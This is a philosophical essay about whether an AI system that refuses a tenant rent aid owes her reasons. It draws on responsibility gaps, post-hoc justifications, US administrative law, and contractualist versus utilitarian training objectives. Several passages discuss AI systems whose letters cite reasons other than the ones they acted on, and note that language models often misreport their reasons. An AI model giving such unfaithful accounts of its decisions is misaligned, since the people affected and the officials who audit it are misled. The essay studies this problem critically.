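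An energy company has no face either, and it feels no remorse, but its customers still demand reasons when it cuts them off, and nobody accepts its lack of feelings as an excuse. One reply is that a company's responsibility really belongs to its people. Coeckelbergh (2019) takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, saying that an organisation's responsibility remains traceable to human beings.

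That is harder to defend when a group acts on reasons that most of its members reject. Suppose Dana appeals to a panel of three. The panel must refuse her if her income is over the limit and no exemption applies, and it votes on each point separately.

| | Is her income over the limit? | Is she without an exemption? | Should we refuse her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
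| Colin | No | Yes | No |
| The panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel refuses Dana although two of its three members would have paid her. It owes her its reasons, but only Amir believes them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used cases like this to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their view, an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about the options and controls which one it takes, whether or not it has feelings. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), List has since argued that we could plausibly treat some AI systems as akin to group agents and attribute a form of moral and legal responsibility to them.

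The comparison is a weaker argument than it seems for saying that Dana's system can owe reasons. The panel feels nothing, but Beth does, and Dana can persuade or shame her. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information from it, discuss that information with it and sanction it. A company meets all three conditions through its staff and assets. The housing system can supply information and, in a limited way, discuss it, but it owns nothing that a court could take and has no authority to change the rules.

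Some of these gaps are institutional, and a legislature could fill them by giving a system a compensation fund and the power to reverse its own decisions. So companies are a good counterexample to the claim that whoever answers for a decision must be capable of remorse. They are weaker evidence that we could do without remorse altogether, because every company ever held responsible has had people inside it who could feel it.

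### Answers from the machine itself

Most accounts of responsibility for technology focus on the agent, asking who was in control and who knew what. Coeckelbergh adds the person on the receiving end, whom he calls the responsibility patient. Dana may demand reasons because the decision affects her, and someone who uses AI to make that decision but can't explain it has failed in a duty to her. He argues that only humans can really give reasons, so the people who develop and use the system owe them to her. Explainable software matters because it helps those people give reasons.

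This argument does more to show that Dana is owed an answer than to show who owes it. Her claim has the considerable advantage of not depending on any theory of machine minds. But Coeckelbergh openly assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible, so his argument cannot be used against someone who thinks they can.

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, objects that sending people to a human proxy loses the direct exchange that is usually best when one person wrongs another. In that exchange, the injured person complains, and the other explains, makes excuses or admits the wrong. Because we deal with devices daily and rarely with their makers, Tigard wants some devices to recognise and respond to demands for answers. An elderly woman whose lights have dimmed could ask her robotic assistant why, and it might reply that she sleeps better when night-time settings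 start at 19:00. He concedes that machines are not truly answerable as moral agents. He claims only that such devices might keep us from feeling cut off from a world that depends on devices, and doesn't insist that we build them.

This gives a city a reason to let Dana question the system, but it does not show that the system owes her anything. Tigard also separates answers from explanations, and says that an answer can satisfy us without giving the precise reason for the behaviour. If a friend asks why you chew with your mouth open, an apology is enough. That standard is sensible for table manners and perhaps for dimmed lights, but for refusals of rent aid it would let the system soothe Dana with a post-hoc rationalisation.

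Kropf (2026) goes further than Tigard. *Should Care Robots Answer?* imagines a robot that chairs a discussion in a nursing home and reveals private stories about a resident, Tom. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from the robot because its action affected his interests and because someone can meaningfully address such a demand to it. On Kropf's view, the programmed and learned structures that led the robot to one action instead of another are functional equivalents of reasons. The robot is therefore answerable, but it is not accountable, because it feels no remorse and does not care about sanctions. Kropf thinks that critics who reject robot answerability because robots cannot suffer punishment confuse answerability with accountability.

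Kropf is right that unfitness for punishment does not settle whether something can answer. But Tom's injured interests only show that he may demand an answer from someone. If a faulty intercom had broadcast the same stories, he would have complained to the home. The robot differs from the intercom because it can reply and had something like reasons for its action, but its reply is worth having only if it reports those reasons. Kropf makes sincerity part of a good answer and finds that current robots are sincere only in a minimal sense, which requires that their outputs reliably reflect their internal processes and are not shaped by an intention to deceive. Dana's letter could fail even that test, because a system with no intention to deceive can still cite her income when her earlier applications caused the refusal.

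### Becoming answerable by having to answer

So far the dispute has assumed that something must already be able to answer for itself before we can properly demand that it does. In *Scaffolding agency*, McGeer questions this assumption, arguing that reactions such as resentment and gratitude help to build the capacities that responsible agents need. She and Pettit have argued that people respond to reasons partly because they are sensitive to what others expect of them. For example, a four-year-old may have had no real reason for hitting her brother, but being asked why she did it teaches her to look for one. *Find the Gap* (2024) adapts this idea to AI. It agrees with Tigard that we should look for ways to make AI systems more answerable to the people they affect, and adds that we can justify our practices of holding others responsible by their power to improve responsible agents.

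Training by reward works roughly as follows: people react to what a model writes, and their reactions change what it writes later. A developer could conclude from this that treating models as answerable will eventually make them answerable.

The resemblance is fairly superficial. The child faces the brother she hit, while Dana's system learned from the ratings of people who had never met her. When Dana complains, her words may change its replies for the rest of the conversation, but they don't change the network unless someone later trains it on them. A reproach like "You hurt him" also gives the child a reason, whereas a low score only makes certain responses less likely. Developers can also train models on written reasons, which narrows this difference. Sambrotta adds that when we correct a child, we treat her as having committed herself to something, and he thinks that training a model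 involves nothing comparable.

*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) quotes McGeer as saying that the reactions must be "experienced as a form of moral address". If that requires consciousness, reward training would not be enough, however well the resulting system behaved. If it requires only that the reactions make the agent more sensitive to moral reasons, reward training might be enough, and we would have to test the system's moral competence in unfamiliar cases.

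Her account applies more easily to the housing office. An official who has to explain refusals to angry tenants every week will start to notice which refusals he can't defend, and may press the contractor to fix them. If the system takes over all of those conversations, the office loses this way of learning.

### Too many people to ask

Suppose the system really did refuse Dana because she had applied twice before. It learned this pattern from old cases. No councillor chose it, the contractor didn't know about it and no official looked at her file. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would produce such situations, known as responsibility gaps. Responsibility traditionally requires control over what happens and knowledge of what one is doing. The people behind a learning system may lack both, and if the system can't be responsible either, then nobody is responsible.

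Tigard has argued elsewhere that the gap is an illusion. As Danaher summarises the argument, either we can trace responsibility to some human, so there is no gap, or we can't, so the demand that somebody be responsible was misplaced. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that holding designers responsible after the fact requires a way to tell which harms come from the network, which is hard because of how neural networks work. The second half of Tigard's dilemma also doesn't settle Dana's case. If nobody deserves blame for the refusal, looking for a culprit may well be a mistake, but asking for a reason still makes sense.

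Kiener argues that in cases like this, many people can have to answer for the harm. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day they cause one together. Carol and Dan both contributed, and each had a duty to guard against crashes, so each must answer for the whole crash rather than half of it. A smaller contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, but it doesn't remove it. Kiener exempts only someone whose part made no difference because another cause produced the harm first, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that was never used.

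By the same reasoning, Dana could put her question to the councillors who approved the system, the contractor's engineers and testers, the officials who switched it on and whoever chose the old cases. Gap theorists think none of these people is to blame, because none of them controlled the refusal or could have foreseen it. Kiener thinks people must answer for a refusal if they contributed to it and had a duty to prevent wrongful refusals, and all of these people meet that test. Gap theorists and Kiener can both be right, since people may have to answer for a refusal without being to blame for it. Kiener also doubts that we would miss blame much if we had a fair practice of answering. That is hard to accept when an investigation uncovers negligence, and he allows blame in such cases.

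Too many people are answerable for Dana to question them all, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single one out. He proposes that someone suitable take responsibility by declaring that they will answer, which permits others to direct their demands to that person. The city could do this by adding one sentence and a telephone number at the bottom of the letter.

We can distinguish three claims about Dana's refusal: the system owes her reasons, the city owes them and the system only delivers them, or nobody owes them.

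People can owe Dana reasons that they are unable to give. The claim that nobody owes her reasons, which draws its appeal from the responsibility gap, overlooks this. The council decided that income should matter, so on Smith's account it must defend the income limit. Nobody decided that earlier applications should matter, and Kiener's account handles that factor better, because the city put the system to work and had a duty to prevent wrongful refusals. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply strict answerability to people who deploy AI agents for the same reason, that they could have taken precautions beforehand. They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which helps to decide whom to ask first. The council should answer if it forgot to exempt tenants facing eviction, and the contractor should answer if it coded the exemption wrongly. If the system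 did not follow a correctly coded rule, or nobody checked its decisions, those who tested it or should have supervised it should answer. If none of them can discover what led to the refusal, the city still owes Dana an answer and has a strong reason to decide her case again by a method it can explain.

As the city has set it up, the system itself does not owe Dana reasons, because it has no duties of its own and no way to make good on what it says, such as the authority to reverse the refusal when she proves it wrong. A system that had both might owe reasons, since companies can be debtors without having feelings, and Kropf shows that a debtor need not be open to punishment. Treating the city's system as the debtor would also give officials an easy way to dismiss complaints, since they could reply to every one that the system had already explained itself.

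This means the city owes the reasons and the system only delivers them, like a clerk who reads out a decision. This works only if the city accepts that the system's statements bind it and gives Dana a person to go to when she disputes them. Sparrow and Flenady point out that an official who can say only "the machine said so" is excusing himself without justifying anything. They think that someone with a record of sound judgment can vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably for long enough, even without a full account of how it works. That may be enough to vouch for its decisions, but to stand behind the sentence about Dana's income, the official also needs grounds for believing that her income led the system to refuse her.

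## Must the reason given be the reason acted on?

An official who signs Dana's letter might deny that he needs to know what caused the system's decision. Her income is over the limit and the limit is fair, so he can defend the refusal whatever happened inside the software. Some philosophers would agree. They argue that people affected by a decision mainly need to understand why it is correct, and that a sound argument can give them this understanding even if someone wrote it after the decision.

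### A second model to write the reasons

Defenders of this view describe a system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for it. The second model doesn't try to find out how the first reached its answer, so its argument is a post-hoc rationalisation by design. The defenders see nothing wrong with this as long as the argument states genuine normative reasons.

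Their main argument concerns proxies, facts that correlate with what matters without mattering themselves. Suppose a man with advanced cancer must choose between chemotherapy and palliative care. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His doctor overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of the man's ethnicity, which correlates in its data with preferences like his. If the doctor learned only this operative reason, she still wouldn't know what she had overlooked, and the patient might angrily reject the better option. Both would see what she had missed if the system gave an argument about food instead.

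Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *Justifiability and AI* that understanding how a decision came about is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, and we would stop trusting a fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs if we could see that it marked down anyone who drove a red sports car. They conclude that a patient near the bottom of a kidney queue should ask for normative reasons. They would not usually let a second model supply these reasons, because they doubt that machines can settle conflicts between values.

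The sports car example also supports the other side. We would distrust that algorithm only because we had learned the reason it acted on. If a second model had written each unlucky patient a sensible letter about tissue match and survival, we might never have learned about the sports cars.

### Accuracy against argument

Critics say that such arguments add nothing to a system's record. Suppose system A decides 99% of cases correctly and gives no reasons, while system B decides 80% correctly and gives an argument each time. If the two disagree about Dana, the critics say we should follow A. Defenders answer that this depends on B's argument. A is wrong in one case in a hundred, and B may have found a fact showing that Dana's is one of those cases. If B argues that the council waives the income limit for tenants with an eviction date, and Dana has one, then A's record gives us little reason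 to refuse her.

If both systems answer yes or no and their errors are independent, A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, while B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. So when they disagree, the odds favour A by about 25 to 1 before anyone reads B's argument. The argument should change our minds only if we would be more than 25 times as likely to find it convincing when B is right as when B is wrong. A claim about an eviction date can meet this standard, since anyone can look up the rule and the court notice. But if a reader accepts 90% of B's sound arguments and 30% of its bad ones, the odds still favour A by about 8 to 1 after the reader accepts one.

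Many readers are probably like that, and B writes an argument whether or not its decision is correct. Its fluency could lead officials to accept mistakes that they would otherwise have caught. The defenders offer three replies:

1. Whether an argument justifies a decision is a separate question from whether people can tell that it does.
2. Arguments don't replace reliability. Developers can aim for both, and a system that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer bad arguments.
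3. People may be poor at spotting errors in someone else's argument, but they are worse at constructing sound arguments from nothing. This is why scientists have peer review.

Soundness and persuasiveness differ, but a city considering buying such a system needs to know how its staff will respond to the arguments. People may even check a system less carefully when it is more reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need!* reports an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose system was 75% accurate.

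The comparison with peer review has better support. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments, then assess arguments that supposedly came from others, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they rejected it more often when it was invalid. They believed that it contradicted their own answer, which probably made them stricter. Dana has a similar motive to resist an argument for refusal, but an official with forty files to close does not.

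The two-model design also assumes that a person reads the argument before deciding. Its defenders imagine a banker who requires a credit score of 700 from everyone. Unknown to him, the algorithm that advises him requires 710 from Indian applicants, but none of them happens to score between 700 and 710. He makes the decisions he would have made alone, for the same reasons, so the defenders think his procedure is fair even if the algorithm is not. This is persuasive only because the banker himself acts on the credit score. Nobody reads Dana's file before the system refuses her. If a second model wrote her letter, it would defend the refusal with an argument that had played no part in it.

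### When the letter and the decision come apart

Dana's letter cites only her income. Whether that is a good reason and whether it led to the refusal are separate matters.

| | Her income led to the refusal | Her earlier applications led to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **She is over a fair limit** | A good reason, which the system acted on | A good reason, which made no difference |
| **She is under the limit, but the payroll record is wrong** | A bad reason, which the system acted on | A bad reason, which made no difference |

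If the payroll record is wrong, Dana can bring in her payslips and have it corrected. That will get her the money only if her income led to the refusal.

If she is over the limit, checking the letter against her file will turn up nothing wrong. But the system also refuses another tenant who has applied twice before, even though he is under the limit. His letter cites a missing signature, yet the system never refuses first-time applicants for that. Both letters are true and give grounds that the city's rules allow, but the system is refusing people because they have applied before.

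Defenders of composed justifications reply that auditors can catch such inconsistencies by comparing the stated reasons across many cases, without looking inside the model. They add that audits would still be needed even if auditors could see inside it, because unfairness often shows only in the pattern of decisions. Audits would catch a system that applied two different income limits to similar tenants, but they work less well when the rules offer many grounds for refusal. An auditor who read only the refusal letters would find that every signature really was missing. She would have to look for missing signatures among the approved applications too, and then work out that earlier applications made the difference, at which point she would be looking for the operative reason.

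Baum and colleagues want explanations to reveal, from the start, the reason the system acted on. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who places a Black applicant, April, among his top three candidates, while the hiring system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for choosing April, who has relevant experience, excellent grades and a useful foreign language. The system may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against Black women. Herbert can't tell which, so either following the system or overruling it would be arbitrary. If he knew the reason for its decision, he could see whether the two assessments differed on a fact, such as the length of April's experience, or on how much that fact should count.

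A second model could write Herbert a paragraph about staff turnover in either case. A sound paragraph should affect what he thinks of April, but he can't learn from it whether to listen to the system when it rejects the next applicant. Baum and colleagues argue that when a system responds to the facts that actually favour a decision, its good recommendations are more than luck and will hold up across a wide range of cases. They accept that a long record of success can sometimes provide this assurance instead. But such a record is hard to keep in hiring, because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

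They also reply to the point about proxies, arguing that a proxy can be very useful to someone checking for bias even if it is useless to a patient choosing a treatment. If the explanation cites April's college, her hobbies and her postcode, Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and start to suspect discrimination.

### What American courts demand of officials

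American administrative law has dealt for decades with justifications composed after a decision, because government lawyers can usually find new arguments for it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud, but it would not let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. They would get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down.

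The Court held that the precedents did not go that far. The Commission then defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganisations. The Court accepted that the Commission could have relied on this experience, but found that it had not, and sent the case back. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that the agency relied on when it acted.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the Court was only making the Commission use more words. He was partly right, since the Commission reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Court upheld that result in 1947. By then, however, the Commission itself had considered and adopted the argument.

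Babic and colleagues compare justifying an AI decision to a court appeal, in which the higher court reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and doesn't ask what actually led her to the decision. But in *Chenery* the Supreme Court distinguished appeals from its review of agencies. A higher court may uphold a correct result that a lower court reached for a wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back for the same result. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. The Court doesn't do this for agencies, because Congress gave the power to make certain choices to them and not to the courts. Dana's housing office is more like an agency. If the council has given the office discretion over hardship cases, a second model that finds a good argument for refusing her has not exercised that discretion,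 and neither would a lawyer who found the same argument.

The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department moved to end a programme that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department's acting head argued mainly that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation inadequate, her successor wrote a memo in 2018 that added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them. The department could have explained its original reasons more fully or made a fresh decision for new reasons, but it could not use new reasons to defend the old decision. Justice Kavanaugh would have accepted the later memo because it came from the official in charge and not from lawyers during a lawsuit.

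An agency could satisfy this rule with a pretext if it stated the pretext in time. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found his decision reasonable and reasonably explained, but a majority of five sent it back because they concluded that he had contrived the explanation.

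The department's own papers showed the mismatch. After the lawsuits began, Ross disclosed in an extra memo that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked the Justice Department to request it. The challengers then demanded the complete record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. These pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and they contained no hint of an interest in voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Its letter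 drew heavily on the work of Ross's staff, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. If the Commerce Department had kept only the announcement, nobody could have shown any of this, and a city that stores only its system's letters would be equally hard to challenge.

The majority accepted that officials often have unstated political motives, and held that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because there were others. But here the only stated reason seemed to have played no part in the decision. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason, and he predicted endless disputes about motives. The government dropped the question within weeks, though a printing deadline also put pressure on it.

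American law is still unclear about cases in which the true reason would have made no difference. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) describes how the Food and Drug Administration failed to consider some companies' marketing plans, then argued that the plans would not have changed its decision. The Supreme Court acknowledged a tension between *Chenery* and the rule that judges should overlook harmless errors. Dana's city could similarly argue that her income would have ruled her out even if the system had ignored her earlier applications. That would be a fairly good response to her claim for this month's money, but not to the tenant with the missing signature.

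### Do people know their own reasons?

People often misreport why they acted without meaning to deceive. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, almost all said it had not.

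Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. In a later experiment, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. The moral survey is the most relevant to Dana's case, because people may have had no particular reason for choosing one face or pair of stockings over another.

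Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results by arguing that human reasoning evolved mainly for justifying ourselves, persuading others and judging their attempts to persuade us. If so, we should not expect the reasons people give to describe accurately what caused them to act. But giving a reason can still commit the speaker to treating similar cases the same way. If a caseworker says she refused a tenant because of his income, her colleagues can expect her to treat similar tenants the same way and object if she doesn't.

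One could object that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. *Accuracy is not all you need!* attributes a version of this objection to the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors have long used treatments without understanding why they work. The objection is fair against anyone who expects an AI system to report every cause of its output, since no person could do that. It is weaker against the more modest demand that Dana's letter name the main consideration that led to her refusal.

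We already ask more of people who hold public power than of shoppers, as Ross's case shows. Even Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court should take notice if the trial judge took a bribe. A software system's reasons are also much easier to check than a person's. The city can run a hundred counterfactual tests on Dana's file without intruding on anyone. Courts are reluctant to investigate a minister's motives because that intrudes on another branch of government, and a caseworker can't forget Dana and decide her case again.

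Hidden reasons also do more damage in a system that handles every case. A caseworker's prejudice against repeat applicants affects only her own files, and her colleagues may not share it. Human caseworkers are also under at least some pressure to act consistently with the reasons they have given, but when one model decides and another writes the letters, nothing makes the first model's later decisions consistent with those letters. Language models, like people, often misreport their reasons, so a stricter test for them would be justified by how easily we can run it and how many people a single fault can harm.

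### What Dana wants the reason for

If Dana only wants to know whether she should get money this month, the letter doesn't have to give the reason that was acted on. A correct argument about her income and the limit answers her question, whoever wrote it. The same is true when a doctor and patient choose a treatment, or when the council debates whether the limit is too low.

An applicant for rent aid needs the reason the system acted on if she wants to know what to change before she applies again, because the same system will decide. She also needs it to get a mistake corrected, since correcting a fact that made no difference won't change the result. An auditor looking for hidden bias needs it too, unless the pattern of outcomes reveals the bias. An official who wants to vouch for the next thousand decisions needs either the reasons the system acts on or a long record of decisions that someone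 has independently marked right or wrong, and such records are rare for rent aid.

Dana may also want to hold the city to the reason in its letter. For that, the city has to adopt the reason and apply it to everyone, which it can do even if the reason played no part in the original refusal. An official could set that refusal aside, decide her case again based on her income, and treat the next tenant the same way. The letter would then give the actual reason for the decision in force.

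## What would it mean to train for justifiability to each person affected?

Suppose the city tells its contractor that the system's decisions must be justifiable to the tenants they affect. The engineers have to turn this into something that training can reward or teach, and they could reasonably interpret it in four ways:

1. The system should act justifiably. Training would reward decisions that the city could defend to the people affected, even if the system never wrote a word about them.
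2. The system should learn from reasons. The engineers would teach it why the council set an income limit, as well as showing it cases that officials had decided under the limit.
3. The system should give reasons that survive challenge. Training would reward arguments that still stood after someone had tried to refute them.
4. The system should report its operative reasons truly. Training would reward letters that named whatever had in fact led to the decision.

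A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. It could pay the right tenants and be unable to explain why. It could also truthfully tell Dana that it refused her because she had applied twice before, but the decision would still be a bad one. Acting justifiably matters somewhat more, because even the best letter does little for a tenant the city should have paid.

A city could defend almost any refusal by telling its taxpayers that the fund does a lot of good overall, but a refusal is harder to justify to Dana, who lost out.

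### Complaints instead of totals

T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known test of whether a decision is justifiable to each person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defended a form of contractualism in which an act is wrong if it would break any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that you can't reasonably reject a principle merely because it burdens you. If every alternative would burden somebody else more than this principle burdens you, you should withdraw your objection.

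Scanlon restricts what can count as an objection. It has to be personal, so nobody can object on behalf of a group or on the ground that the world as a whole would be worse. It also has to be generic, based on what people in that position usually have reason to want and not on one person's unusual tastes. But it need not concern well-being. A rule that distributes aid by race may leave the losers no poorer than a lottery would, but they can still object that the rule gives them less because of their race.

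Utilitarians instead add up everyone's well-being and prefer whatever produces the largest total. The two approaches can disagree about ordinary decisions. Suppose the fund has €30,000 left this month and 100 eligible applicants, five of whom face eviction. Rule A gives every applicant €300. Rule B gives the five €6,000 each, enough to clear their arrears, and gives the others nothing. Suppose also that we can measure benefit in units, and that €300 is worth 3 units to anyone, while €6,000 is worth 40 to a tenant facing eviction.

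| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of the five facing eviction | 3 | 40 |
| Benefit to each of the other 95 | 3 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 300 | 200 |
| Largest individual complaint against the rule | 37 | 3 |

A utilitarian who trusted these figures would choose rule A. But a tenant facing eviction can complain that rule A gives her 3 units instead of 40, a loss of 37. Nobody loses more than 3 under rule B. If we compare the complaints one pair at a time, as Scanlon originally proposed, we would choose rule B.

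An engineer could turn both approaches into scores for training. If *u*ᵢ(*R*) is the benefit person *i* gets under rule *R*, the utilitarian score is the sum of *u*ᵢ(*R*) over all applicants, and higher is better. Person *i*'s complaint against *R* is the largest benefit she could get under any available rule, minus *u*ᵢ(*R*). The contractualist score is the largest of these complaints, and lower is better.

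Training on people's preferences could easily produce rule A as well. If the contractor asked all 100 applicants which rule would be better for them, 95 would choose A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual way of training a model on many raters' choices is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. With only two options, the Borda count picks the one most voters prefer.

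Both scores assess single decisions, but Scanlon thinks it essential to test general principles, because people need to be able to rely on how others will treat them. Derek Parfit, one of his main critics, imagined that Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more, so White seems to have the stronger complaint if Grey keeps it. In his 2025 paper *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon replies that we have to consider life under a rule that lets people claim organs whenever they would benefit more from them. Nobody's organs would be secure, and White could keep his new one only until someone with a stronger need claimed it.

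Tenants have similar reasons to want a dependable rule. Even tenants who are up to date with their rent would like to know that the fund could save their home if they lost their job. The table does not count that assurance, which favours rule B.

### Many small complaints

Comparing complaints in pairs gives the same answer however many people are on each side. The five tenants would still win if a million people could each have had 3 units instead. Parfit thought this feature of the theory led to clearly false conclusions. In one of his examples, Blue and a million others will die at 30 unless we act. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everybody, including Blue, live to 35. Blue loses 35 years if we help everybody, and each of the others loses only five if we help Blue, so comparing their complaints in pairs favors helping Blue alone.

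Parfit suggested that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, and that we can weight claims this way and still add them up. In the case of the fund, the five would gain 185 units from a switch to rule B and the other 95 would lose 285. Rule B therefore comes out ahead once a unit for a tenant facing eviction counts a little more than one and a half times as much as a unit for anyone else. So the council could choose rule B without being contractualist.

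Scanlon now thinks he made a mistake about numbers, and he has given up the strictly pairwise comparison. In the standard example, one stranger is on one rock and five are on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing complaints one pair at a time gives no reason to save the five. Scanlon used to treat this as a conflict with common sense, but he now thinks it conflicts with contractualism itself, because a principle that ignores four of the people on the rocks does not take everyone's reasons into account. He also writes that developing a specific theory and naming it "contractualism" may both have been errors, though he doesn't regret offering the theory.

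His new argument has three steps:

1. The lone stranger asks whether she can reject a principle that tells rescuers to save the larger group. She has to consider what her rejection would cost each of the five. These costs add up as reasons for her, just as a father has more reason to leave work early if his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise.
2. Her own reason to want to live balances the same reason in one of the five. Four remain, so she cannot reasonably reject the principle.
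3. One of the five now considers a principle that lets rescuers save the lone stranger instead. Her companions do not make her own objection any stronger, but their reasons balance the reason on the other side. Nothing is left to set against her objection, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

The argument works when everyone stands to lose the same thing. When losses are unequal, someone has to decide how many small ones balance a large one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account. Suppose we add up the units, so that 13 losses of 3 are enough to balance one loss of 37. Then 65 small complaints would balance the five large complaints against rule A, with 30 small ones left over, so a tenant facing eviction could no longer reasonably reject rule A.

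Scanlon responds that some reasons are not relevant to some decisions, so they should not be counted. In his Transmitter Room example, a technician is in great pain at a television station, and the station can help him only by interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon now thinks that the technician's pain cancels the station's obligation to show the match, so there are no viewers' claims to add up. The size of the audience would matter if the station were choosing a time for routine maintenance. He accepts that deciding which reasons are relevant is broadly a moral question, and that this weakens his theory as an explanation of morality.

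It is unclear whether losing €300 is, for a poor household, like missing fifteen minutes of a match. A tenant who can't pay her heating bill would say it isn't. On Scanlon's current view, then, the council can't get its answer from the table alone, and an engineer who wanted a contractualist score would have to make a moral judgment about which losses to count.

The result also depends on when people compare the rules. Suppose the council had to choose before anyone knew who would face eviction, and every applicant had the same 5% chance of being among the five. Rule B would then be worth 5% of 40, or 2 units, to each applicant, and rule A would be worth 3. Everyone would therefore have better prospects under rule A, which utilitarians prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, now give at least some weight to people's prospects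 beforehand, because otherwise they would have to forbid driving. But the more weight they give to these prospects, the harder it is to distinguish contractualism from utilitarianism in practice. Scanlon can reply that security against homelessness is worth more than its average benefit, which is why people buy insurance. That is a good reply, but it again requires someone to judge how much security is worth.

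### Fair processes and agreed roles

Several researchers have applied contractualist ideas to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the right goals or values. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling criticise two common views, that an AI system should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that both views give too little guidance to systems that serve several parties in different fields, and give too little weight to the need to justify a system's operation to the people it influences. For example, a contractor could carry out the council's intentions perfectly and still have no justification to offer a tenant whom those intentions harmed.

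Gabriel and Keeling propose that developers should align systems with principles chosen through fair processes, since people hold different beliefs about value. Engineers would then not have to work out for themselves which allocation is justifiable, but someone would still have to decide who helps choose the principles, and on what terms. Those terms would make a large difference. A simple vote among the 100 applicants would leave the five to be evicted, because the other 95 do better under rule A.

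Schuster and Kilov (2025) give further grounds for looking at the process in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives us enough reason to believe a model's controversial outputs or makes those outputs politically legitimate. The disagreement about rules A and B is a reasonable moral disagreement, and more ratings would not resolve it.

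Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each system with norms for its role that all stakeholders negotiate and agree on. A system that distributes public money would follow different norms from a tenant's personal assistant, which can legitimately take the tenant's side. They also suggest how reasonable rejection might work in training. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. If every answer counts equally, training will favour such a model. The developers could instead give copyright holders a veto, on the ground that mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously.

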